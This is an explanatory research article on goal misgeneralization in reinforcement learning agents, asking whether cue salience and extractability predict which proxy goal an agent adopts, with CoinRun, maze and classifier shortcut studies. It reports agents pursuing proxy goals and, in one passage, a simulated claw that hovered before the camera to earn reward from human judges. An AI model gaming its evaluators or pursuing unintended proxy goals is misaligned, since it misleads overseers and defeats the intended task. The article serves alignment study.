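# Whether cue-salience findings predict proxy goals in reinforcement learning agents

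## What does it mean to predict an agent's goal from the salience of a cue?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number as its reward when things go well, and gradually learns to act in ways that bring more reward. Suppose an agent steers a mouse through mazes and earns reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The walls differ from maze to maze, but during training the cheese is always in the top right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" then earn exactly the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in such mazes. When they moved the cheese after training, the agent went to the corner.

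Research on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labeled with the right answer, suggests one way to try to predict the mouse's behavior before training. When two properties of a picture both indicate the label, networks tend to rely on the one that is easier to pick up. If the same holds for agents, measuring how readily a network picks up "cheese" and "corner" might reveal where the mouse will go. But this inference applies a finding about supervised learning to reinforcement learning, which differs in several ways, and it can be read as a stronger or weaker claim.

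### How the agent learns

At each step the agent receives an observation (for the mouse, an image of the maze) and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the experiments relevant here, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end point, such as reaching the cheese. Training aims for a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 0.99 per step makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Two goals with equal rewards therefore give the same return only if the agent reaches them in the same number of steps.

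Many agents have two parts: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the return still to come from a given situation. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. Most of the relevant experiments use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes small steps by removing the incentive to shift an action's probability by more than a set fraction, usually between 10 and 30 per cent, in one round of updates. The agent explores by sampling actions from its current probabilities. OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* notes that the policy typically becomes less random as training exploits rewards it has already found, and that it can get stuck in a local optimum.

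PPO is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that each update uses only data that the current version of the agent has just collected. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from old episodes, stored in a replay buffer, or from another agent's episodes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training makes better use of the same data. Applying findings about classifiers to agents is complicated by the fact that an agent's behaviour affects the data it collects. A mouse that has begun to drift to the right collects mostly experience of the right-hand side of the maze, whereas a set of labelled pictures stays the same whatever the classifier currently outputs.

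### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Reaching the cheese is the intended goal, the one the reward was meant to make the agent pursue. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, which earns about the same reward in training but no longer coincides with the intended goal in other environments. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment competently pursues a proxy goal instead of the intended one.

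In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define precisely when a proxy goal diverges from the intended goal in a single maze, or level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended goal, as when the cheese is at the other end of the maze. The definition is deliberately asymmetric because what matters is whether training in a level ever penalizes pursuing the proxy.

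*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both plain incompetence and goal misgeneralization in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a bot that already followed that order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it was simply incompetent, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. Goal misgeneralization occurred when they instead replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent deftly followed the new bot around every obstacle and collected one penalty after another, although its observations included its past reward.

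Langosco and colleagues test the distinction by calculating whether a path is more probable if it comes from something that optimizes some reward function (an "agent") or from a fixed rule that optimizes nothing (a "device"). In a small grid world, they compared the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, where a lower number means a more probable path. A policy that headed for the target's former location scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, which made "agent" almost certain. A policy that had memorized one route and did badly from a new starting point scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device, which put the probability of "agent" at about 7 per cent. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so for their video-game agents the researchers used coarser signs of competence, such as whether the agent died or got stuck.

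A badly specified reward is a third case, in which the reward function itself rewards the wrong behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that human judges rewarded for grasping a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping and so earned a high reward. The corner-seeking mouse, by contrast, had a correct reward function and scores badly as soon as the cheese moves. A more careful reward function would not have helped while the cheese stayed in the corner, because any reward for reaching the cheese would also have rewarded reaching the corner.

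### "Goal" as a description of behaviour

When we say that the mouse has the goal of reaching the corner, we are describing what it does in conflict tests, which are environments where cues that agreed during training point to different objects or places. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if we can view it as performing the corresponding task well, without further tuning. The agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it, so several goals can fit the same behaviour. A mouse that ends up in the top right corner may equally well have the goal "move up and right wherever the walls allow", and we can only tell which goal fits by testing it in a maze where the two lead to different places.

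*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures an agent's preference as the proportion of episodes it ends at one object when two are present. The agent can also end at neither. A goal in this sense is a matter of degree. One agent might end at the first object in 70 episodes out of 100, while another, trained in the same way from a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a training run), might do so in 40.

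Ngo and colleagues use a stricter notion, in which a policy has an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome. They treat it as an open question how far existing networks of the usual kind do this. We can forecast conflict-test results without answering that question, but the forecast covers only the kinds of conflict that somebody has specified and may be a poor guide to others.

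Shah and colleagues also count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little extra training would be enough for it to succeed. Suppose the cheese is so faint that the mouse's network hardly registers it. Whether the mouse is pursuing the wrong goal or lacks the capability to find cheese then depends on how quickly it would learn to do so. A very large gap in salience can therefore turn what would have been goal misgeneralization into a capability failure.

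### Salience and its more exact relatives

A cue is a property of the input, such as colour, shape or position, that correlates with the label or the reward during training. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated pictures that each contain one circle and one square, with the colour of each shape correlated with the picture's class. A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label or the reward in the training data. If each shape's colour indicates the right class in 90 pictures out of 100, both cues have a predictivity of 0.9. Making the circle larger leaves the predictivity of its colour at 0.9 but increases the colour's availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the raw input.

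Extractability is how easily a cue can be read out of a particular network's representations. Researchers usually measure it by training a small classifier, called a probe, on those representations. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) probed a language model before its reinforcement learning began and scored each cue by the number of bits the probe needed. The two notions can rank cues differently. For example, a network whose earlier training dealt mostly with squares might represent a small square more clearly than a big circle. Salience is the general word for how readily a given network picks up a cue, however it is measured.

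Predictivity is fairly easy to apply to the maze. If the cheese is always in the corner, the corner predicts the reward perfectly. If the cheese is elsewhere in 2 of 100 training mazes, the corner's predictivity drops to 0.98, while the cheese's stays at 1. Salience is harder to apply because an experimenter can change the cheese's size and colour, but a corner has neither, and it is not obvious what comparable property could be measured.

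Salience can be measured in many ways, even for ordinary visual cues. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus on what makes a cue "simple". The candidate measures include the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, the size of the smallest model that can learn the cue, and how well a linear probe can decode it before training. Paren expects these measures mostly to agree, except in specially constructed cases. Still, with half a dozen measures available, someone who has watched the mouse run to the corner can probably find one by which the corner is the more salient cue. This is a reason to distinguish measured salience, which is obtained before training the agent, from fitted salience, which is inferred afterwards from the behaviour of trained agents.

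### Three claims of rising strength

Langosco and colleagues, who gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, did have expectations about which proxies win. A proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal because it relies on simpler features, or on features that the network and the training algorithm favour. Or it may simply pay more often. They left the matter for future work, asking "what kinds of proxy objectives are agents most likely to learn?" The theory of Abdel Sadek and colleagues does not settle it either, since it establishes when misgeneralization is possible and deliberately leaves out the tendencies that would make it likely. An answer in terms of salience could assert any of the following:

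1. When cues predict reward equally well, the more salient one shapes the goal.
2. Salience can outweigh predictivity, so that an agent follows a salient cue although a less salient one predicts reward better.
3. Salience measured before training forecasts the goal in an environment that nobody has tried.

Testing the claim about equally good predictors requires an experiment that changes only the salience of one cue, followed by conflict tests on agents trained from several seeds. Inferring that colour is more salient than shape because agents prefer it is not enough, since the preference is then the only evidence for the salience. Ideally, the experimenter also reverses which cue is more salient, by making the cheese conspicuous in one condition and faint in the other, and checks that the agents' choices change accordingly. The two goals must also be rewarded equally often and equally soon.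 Otherwise, a result may reflect denser reward, the second reason Langosco and colleagues gave, and have little to do with how readily the network picks up the cue.

Salience outweighs predictivity only if the agent met distinguishing levels in training and still followed the proxy. A theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that the number of such levels matters a great deal. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let a share α of the training mazes be distinguishing. A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average shortfall is at most α. If the cheese is away from the corner in 2 mazes out of 100, the shortfall is at most 0.02. Any training process that stops within 0.02 of the optimum can therefore produce a mouse that only seeks the corner, however salient the cheese. A proxy that persists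 at a small α is thus weak evidence that salience outweighs predictivity. It would be stronger evidence if the share of distinguishing levels needed to turn agents towards the cheese rose as the cheese became fainter.

Hermann and colleagues found both effects in classifiers. The classifiers preferred the more available cue when both cues were equally predictive, and they preferred it even when it was less predictive if its advantage in availability was large enough. Because some use of a weaker cue can be rational when cues are correlated, the researchers subtracted the reliance on each cue that a statistically optimal classifier would show. Studies of agents need a similar baseline. If an agent sees the whole maze and the cheese always marks the reward, the optimal reliance on the corner is zero.

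Forecasting requires more than showing either effect. The forecaster has to choose a measure of salience in advance, apply it to the network before the agent's training, record a prediction of how often the agent will choose each object or place in the conflict tests, and only then train agents in an environment that wasn't used to tune the rule. The forecast also has to beat simpler predictors. One is the heuristic of Ngo and colleagues that, other things being equal, policies are more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. This heuristic makes no prediction when cues are equally predictive of reward, which is where salience should be useful. Another is a simple rule such as "places beat objects". For supervised learners, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports accurate predictions of behaviour outside the training distribution from a theory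 of description lengths. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* states the corresponding target for agents, which is a mapping from the training set-up to the agent's preferences, with probabilities as close as possible to the observed ones. If the salience values in such a mapping are fitted to the choices of trained agents, a good match shows that salience can summarize behaviour. The mapping forecasts from measured salience only if it has those values before the first training episode.

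## What decides which cue an image or text classifier uses?

Predictions about agents draw on experiments with classifiers, where an experimenter can make a cue more conspicuous without making it more informative. Most of these experiments compare a target cue with a spurious one. The target cue determines the label, or at least indicates it as reliably as any other cue does. The spurious cue usually appears alongside the target cue. As with the mouse, only a conflict test shows which of the two a network relies on. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a cue as a shortcut only relative to another cue, and only if results on conflicting examples show that the network relies on it too much.

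### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues worked with numerical data before they used pictures of circles and squares. For each example they sampled a class, +1 or −1, and two numbers, z₁ for the spurious cue and z₂ for the target cue. Each number came from a normal distribution centred on +μ for class +1 and −μ for class −1, so its sign usually matched the class. μ sets the cue's predictivity. With a standard deviation of 1, a μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

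The network never received z₁ and z₂ themselves. Its input was a list of 100 numbers,

x = a₁z₁w₁ + a₂z₂w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions and a₁ and a₂ are amplification factors. Raising a₁ stretches the spurious cue's share of the input, much as enlarging the circle does in a picture, but it doesn't change the sign of z₁ and so leaves the predictivity alone. In a second manipulation the researchers passed a cue through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input, which makes the cue harder to recover without destroying it. Paren uses yet another method, in which a cue is the parity of a string of bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) and a longer string makes the cue less available.

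Hermann and colleagues measured what a trained network relied on by giving it 900 combinations of z₁ and z₂, spread evenly over a grid, and comparing its decisions with the sign of each number. The resulting reliance score is 1 if the decisions follow only the spurious cue and −1 if they follow only the target cue. Shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

The networks that favored the more available cue over the more predictive one had eight hidden layers. The researchers then varied the number of layers while holding the data constant. The spurious cue was amplified 64 times as strongly as the target cue, and the predictivities were 0.85 and 0.9. The bias toward the more available cue grew with the number of layers. Linear networks, which only add up weighted inputs, showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of non-linear units was enough to produce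 it.

A theoretical result in the same paper helps to explain the difference. Training a very wide network with one hidden layer approximates a calculation with a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are as the network represents them. If the hidden units are linear, the network is equally sensitive to both cues whatever their amplification. If they are ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of a and μ. Greater availability can therefore compensate for lower predictivity. For example, a spurious cue with a predictivity of 0.85 overtakes a target cue with 0.9 once its amplification is about 1.2 times as large. The derivation assumes tightly clustered data and simplifies the kernel, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of the threshold in any real network, but it suggests that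 availability need not be overwhelming to matter.

The pattern held in images. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even when that colour was the less predictive cue. Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The bird matched the label in 99 per cent of training pictures. As the background became more predictive, the networks made many more errors on birds in the wrong surroundings than an optimal classifier would. The researchers concluded that the background must be more available than the bird.

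Up to that point, the researchers had only fitted salience. They then enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey, expecting each change to make the background less available. Each change led the networks to classify more of the conflicting pictures by the bird. With at least 500 training runs for each kind of alteration, these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

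Availability is harder to separate from predictivity when it has to be measured in existing data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a cue's measured availability rose as the cue's correlation with the label increased. A forecast that combined such a score with predictivity would partly count predictivity twice. The score also missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another one, which is a problem for predictions involving more than two cues.

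### When every cue predicts the label perfectly

For the mouse whose cheese is always in the corner, the cheese and the corner predict reward equally well. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) sets up the same situation for classifiers, with up to four cues at once. In such a training set, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 only medium green ellipses and class 3 only large blue triangles. The trained network is then tested on images that mix these cues, such as a small green triangle. An output of 1 suggests that the network uses size, 2 suggests colour and 3 suggests shape. Across all combinations of size, colour and shape, a network that uses only colour classifies every image correctly when the labels follow colour, and a third of them correctly when the labels follow size or shape.

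Scimeca and colleagues trained a plain feed-forward network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points, and all of them almost always classified by colour. The ResNet made slightly more use of the other cues, relying on size more than shape and shape more than orientation. When colour no longer indicated the class, the networks relied on size instead. On photographs of faces, they relied on ethnicity more than gender and gender more than age, though these preferences were weaker. None of these three cues could account for the networks' perfect scores on ordinary test photographs, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled cue, which a forecast based only on the experimenter's list of cues would miss.

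Architecture seems to affect how strongly a classifier prefers a cue more than which cue it prefers. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) planted artificial shortcuts in four standard image datasets and found that vision transformers relied on them most and convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNets) least. Higher learning rates increased the reliance. Predicting how often a network will follow a cue, rather than which cue it will usually follow, therefore requires knowing the training settings as well as the data.

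To explain why the networks used colour, Scimeca and colleagues examined parameter space, where each point is one complete setting of a network's weights. Many points classify the training set perfectly, some by colour and others by orientation. To obtain an orientation solution, they trained a network on pictures in which only orientation determined the label. They then compared how much of parameter space each kind of solution occupies.

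In one test, researchers shifted the weights of a trained network by a random amount and trained it again. Networks that had classified by colour returned to colour even after large shifts, while networks that had classified by shape, size or orientation drifted towards colour. In another test, they connected a network that classified by colour to one that classified by orientation, using a path through weight space along which the training error stayed close to zero. Networks along nearly the whole path classified by colour, and only those near the orientation end classified by orientation.

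Networks may often use simple cues because many settings of the weights implement a simple rule. The researchers roughly measured each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the training pictures by that cue. The smallest network had 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, while even 273,000 were too few for orientation. This order matches the networks' order of preference. The explanation draws on an earlier theoretical result that randomly chosen weights implement a function f with probability at most about 2^(−aK+b), where K is the complexity of f and a and b are constants. This upper bound falls exponentially as complexity increases.

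The account is plausible but incomplete. The formula gives an upper limit for weights chosen at random, whereas training changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. Ranking the cues by how large a region surrounds each solution also puts shape ahead of size, but the ResNet preferred size to shape. The ranking covers only four cues, so one swapped pair is a fair part of the evidence.

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019) suggest in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* that when two solutions are equally good, training ends in the one it reaches first. Their small black-and-white images contained two cues to the class: the distribution of a scatter of dots and the combination of three symbols. Each cue used exactly 27 pixels, so neither covered more of the image. A network trained on both cues classified 96 per cent of the images correctly from the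 dots alone and 33 per cent from the symbols alone, which is chance level for three classes. Networks trained on one cue at a time needed about 95 passes through the data to learn the dots and 849 to learn the symbols.

When the researchers made the dots misleading in 23 per cent of the training images, the network used both cues, scoring 85 per cent on symbols alone and 77 per cent on dots alone. Predictivity could therefore make up for a large disadvantage in learning speed. The learning speeds are useful for forecasting because they came from networks trained on each cue separately, so in principle they are available before anyone trains a network on both.

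### Measuring extractability in bits

Pre-training makes some cues easy to read out of a language model and leaves others obscure. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether this difference determines which cue the model uses after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a particular task. They started from a puzzle about BERT, a language model from 2018. When BERT is fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it tends to answer yes whenever the sentences share their words, as in "the lawyer followed the judge" and "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90 per cent accuracy, so a model evidently doesn't always use a cue that a probe can find.

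Lovering and colleagues therefore measured how much effort it takes to find the cue. They used minimum description length (MDL), which *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had introduced for probes. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's representations of 1,000 sentences, but only Alice knows which sentences contain a negation. She wants to send Bob the 1,000 yes-or-no labels in as few bits as possible. Without any learning, she needs one bit per label, or 1,000 bits.

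The method that Lovering and colleagues used, called online coding, saves bits by letting both sides learn along the way:

1. Alice sends a first small block of labels at one bit each.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice sends the next, larger block with a code based on the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
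4. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels.

A correct label adds 0.15 bits to the total if the probe gave it a probability of 0.9, about 0.015 bits if the probe gave it 0.99, and 6.6 bits if the probe was confidently wrong and gave it 0.01. The total is low if the probe becomes accurate after few examples, so the measure has much in common with the learning speeds in Wolnitza and Dellen.

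A probe's accuracy alone can mislead. Voita and Titov probed the lowest layer of a language model for parts of speech, and then for control labels that assigned each word a part of speech at random. The probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), because it was large enough to memorize the words. The description length was greater for the random labels (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits), which reflects the extra effort of memorizing.

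The number of bits grows with the number of examples, so two cues can be compared only if their probes had equally many. The natural baseline is the number of bits needed to send the labels without learning. Measurements can exceed this baseline. For one difficult cue in 200,000 number sequences, Lovering and colleagues measured about 398,000 bits, because probes trained on the small early blocks overfitted and then confidently predicted wrong labels.

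To compare two cues, Lovering and colleagues divide the MDL of the spurious cue by that of the target cue. Suppose the spurious cue takes 50 bits and the target cue 200. The ratio is 50/200 = 0.25, so the spurious cue is much easier to extract, and they would predict that a model fine-tuned on data where the two cues always coincide will rely on the spurious one. If the numbers were swapped, the ratio would be 4, and they would predict that the model will rely on the target cue.

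Networks that start from random weights can also have this kind of head start. Hermann and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen in which image networks were given two equally predictive cues. The networks usually came to represent the cue that a linear probe could read more easily from the untrained network.

### How many counterexamples outweigh an easy cue

Lovering and colleagues tested what happens when the training data contain evidence against the spurious cue, which can't be determined from a ratio of 0.25. They included counterexamples, in which the spurious cue appears without the target cue and the label follows the target. Suppose the task is to recognize grammatical sentences, and the noun just before the verb is singular in all the grammatical ones. "The friends of the judge is here" is then a counterexample, because it has the singular noun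 but is ungrammatical. They varied the share of counterexamples from none to half of the training set.

The researchers first trained small networks from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious cue was that the sequence contained a 2. When the target cue was that the sequence contained a 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the networks classified without error after training on data in which only 0.1 per cent of examples contradicted the spurious cue. When the target cue was that the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the networks still failed even when a large part of the training data contradicted the spurious cue.

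Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of cues for language models around three rules of English grammar. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model performed almost perfectly, then calculated the rank correlation between this share and the MDL ratio. A correlation of −1 would mean that the pair with the higher ratio always needed a smaller share of counterexamples. On a project page, they also report the correlation between the ratio and the average test score, where +1 would be perfect.

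| Model | Ratio and counterexamples needed | Ratio and average test score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| Small network with pre-trained word vectors | −0.58 | 0.14 |

Extractability and counterexamples together predict reliance fairly well in BERT and RoBERTa, but in GPT-2 the result depends noticeably on the scoring method. When the target cue was much easier to extract than the spurious cue, the models largely ignored the spurious cue even without counterexamples. The MDL of the target cue alone barely predicted reliance in RoBERTa (0.14) or GPT-2 (−0.08), so a forecaster has to measure the competing cue as well.

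Lovering and colleagues compared cues that already differed in extractability, without changing the extractability of any one cue, and they acknowledge that they have not shown extractability to be the cause. Their rank correlation also depends only on the order of the pairs, so it cannot be used to predict how many counterexamples a ratio of 0.25 requires.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* explains how the choice of cue depends on the number of training examples, N. It models training as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description consists of a rule and corrections for the rule's errors. The rule is stated once, but the corrections take up more space as N grows. A simple but unreliable rule therefore gives the shorter description when N is small, and a complex but reliable rule does when N is large.

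Suppose that the spurious rule takes 50 bits to state, and that the target rule takes 200 bits and makes no errors. If the spurious cue has a predictivity of 0.9, encoding the spurious rule's errors adds about 0.47 bits per example, so the target rule gives the shorter total description after 150/0.47, or roughly 320, examples. At a predictivity of 0.98, the errors add about 0.14 bits per example, and the switch comes after about 1,060 examples. At a predictivity of 1, the spurious rule makes no errors either, so it gives the shorter description however much data the experimenter adds.

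The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was a simple spurious cue, and a set of faint patterns at the edge of the image was a complicated one. They estimated the complexity of each rule by training networks on one cue at a time, then predicted how much data it would take for a network trained on all the cues to switch from one to another. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

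More data did not always help. When the edge patterns predicted the label better than the digit did, networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data but switched to the patterns once there were enough examples to make memorizing them worthwhile. So which cue a network prefers depends on how much data there is. The theory assumes that each rule uses separate cues and predicts abrupt switches, but the trained networks mixed cues and switched gradually. The theory also does not yet cover tasks in which several cues each carry part of the information.

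### What the experiments hold fixed

All of these results come from fixed datasets, so it makes sense to measure a cue's MDL on a sample and apply the result to the whole of training. The compression theory also requires fixed data, because its N counts independent examples from one unchanging source.

Every input in these datasets also has a label. When a classifier follows the spurious cue on a counterexample, its answer is wrong, and the label immediately provides the correct one. Each such error counts against the spurious rule in the calculation of 320 examples. A mouse in a maze gets no labels for its individual steps. It gets a reward when it reaches the cheese, which gives it information only about the route it took.

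The experimenters also chose how predictive each cue was. Hermann and colleagues set this with μ, and Lovering and colleagues set it with the share of counterexamples. Cruz and colleagues replaced the labels with rewards, but they still took their prompts from a prepared set and chose how many would contradict the spurious cue. In a maze, an experimenter can choose how often the cheese is in the corner, but how often the agent finds it elsewhere depends partly on where the agent goes.

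## Why do some agents head for a place instead of the rewarded object?

The best-known agents that pursued a proxy goal went to the place where an object had always been and ignored the object. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) described the first of these agents, and Langosco and colleagues published an extended version of the paper in 2022. The experiments look like a natural test case for salience because, in the basic versions, the object and the place predicted reward equally well during training, so something other than predictivity must have led the agents to the place.

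The agents played games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes. They trained with PPO and saw only the image on the screen. Most trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and earns its reward by touching a coin at the far right. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random spots that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

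A randomly placed coin often lies in the agent's way, so even an agent that ignores coins will collect some of them. Langosco and colleagues therefore compared their agents with a policy for which the coin is invisible and that collects coins only by accident. An agent shows signs of pursuing the coin only if it misses fewer coins than this policy does.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels, and tested all of them in levels where it was always placed randomly. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, and goal failures, in which it missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. Goal failures became rarer as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin increased. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the same results on the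 forum LessWrong (jbkjr is Koch's user name). A commenter there, adamShimi, pointed out that a share of just 2 per cent had cut goal failures to about a third. Capability failures became more common, and adamShimi guessed that these agents had learned that running right was not enough, but had not become competent at anything better.

The effect of the 2 per cent is surprising because, under the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a nearly optimal agent can ignore the coin in these conditions. PPO evidently kept learning from the few levels in which ignoring the coin lowered the agent's reward. Lovering and colleagues found that when a language model needed few counterexamples to learn a target cue, the cue was usually relatively easy for the model to extract. If the same is true here, the coin was not much harder to detect than whatever the agent used instead. The comparison is loose,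 since a share of game levels differs from a share of labelled sentences. Later experiments with rare distinguishing levels measure the required share more carefully.

### Cheese in a growing corner

For the maze, the team trained 15 networks. During training, the first always found the cheese in the top right square, the second somewhere in the top right 2 × 2 squares, and so on up to 15 × 15. In tests with the cheese anywhere in the maze, the networks trained with larger regions reached it more often.

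Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* and found that the two with the smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. The network trained with a 5 × 5 region reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Even the 15 × 15 network occasionally went to the corner instead of the cheese, although mazes are at most 25 squares wide and a region of that size covers many of them entirely.

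Enlarging the region makes the corner a worse predictor of reward and gives the network more practice at locating cheese, but it doesn't make the cheese bigger or brighter. So the experiment shows that agents, like classifiers, respond to how predictive a cue is. It leaves open whether salience determined which cue agents followed in the 1 × 1 case, where both cues predicted reward perfectly.

### Keys and chests

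The third game, Keys and Chests, is a useful comparison because its proxy goal concerns an object rather than a place. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

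Suppose a training level has three keys and six chests. The agent can open only three chests, so every key is worth fetching. In a test level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

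Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because this goal is less sparse than the intended one. A reward for collecting keys would come at least as often as the real reward, since opening a chest always uses up a key, and it would come earlier. The difference is greatest at the start of training, when an agent that still moves more or less at random needs one lucky encounter to get a key but two, in the right order, to open a chest. Collecting a key gives no reward by itself, but in the training levels an agent with a key could nearly always get a reward by using it to open a chest.

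### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

The CoinRun agent chooses actions without using its critic, which only guides training, so the agent can pursue something other than what the critic rates highly. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues recorded its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most influenced the estimate, and the wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin.

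They then made the wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually is in training. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it carried on to the right. If the actor had the same goal as the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or returned to it after passing through. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall", while the actor had learned something like "move right".

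A simple salience account doesn't easily explain why the actor and the critic ended up with different goals. They are separate layers on top of one shared network that processes the image, so both work from the same representation. If the most extractable cue in that representation determined the goal, both should have ended up with the same one. But they are trained to produce different outputs. The critic estimates the reward still to come, which depends on the distance to the end of the level, so the wall is informative. The actor only picks a move, and in CoinRun the best move is nearly always to the right. Predicting goals from salience would therefore require considering what each part of the agent uses the cue for.

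### Four explanations

One possible explanation is that the place is a more salient cue than the object. Koch and colleagues come close to this when they write that the model's inductive biases favour the positional feature over the visual one. The explanation fits the critic quite well, since an end wall takes up far more of the screen than a coin. It fits the actor less well, because an agent that walks through the wall isn't treating the wall as its destination. In the maze, it is unclear what the salient cue would be. Mazes vary in size and the game surrounds the smaller ones with padding, so the top right corner isn't at a fixed spot on the screen, and the network has to infer its location from the walls.

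**The agent follows a simple rule that needs no cue.** Koch and colleagues proposed that the agent learns to run to the end because the actions are simple: it just moves as far right as possible. This explains the 114 passages through the wall better than any cue does. Extractability only partly applies to this case, because a probe can only be trained on something that varies, and "right" is constant. A constant rule also has a very short description, so on description length it would beat any cue that predicts the reward equally well.

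Scimeca and colleagues explained the preference for colour by saying that simpler solutions occupy more of parameter space. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 blog post, applies this explanation to goals as an untested intuition. It also compares "go to the end of the level" with "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". The second goal contains the first, so it must be more complex, but it is much less obvious that "go to the coin" is more complex than "go to the end". A commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than their complexity.

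The rule also works less well for the maze. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one route leads to the corner, and an agent that only pushed up and right would get stuck in dead ends. adamShimi replied to jbkjr and Langosco that navigating to a corner seems significantly more complex than always moving right. An agent heading for the corner avoids only the work of locating the cheese, and still has to find a route.

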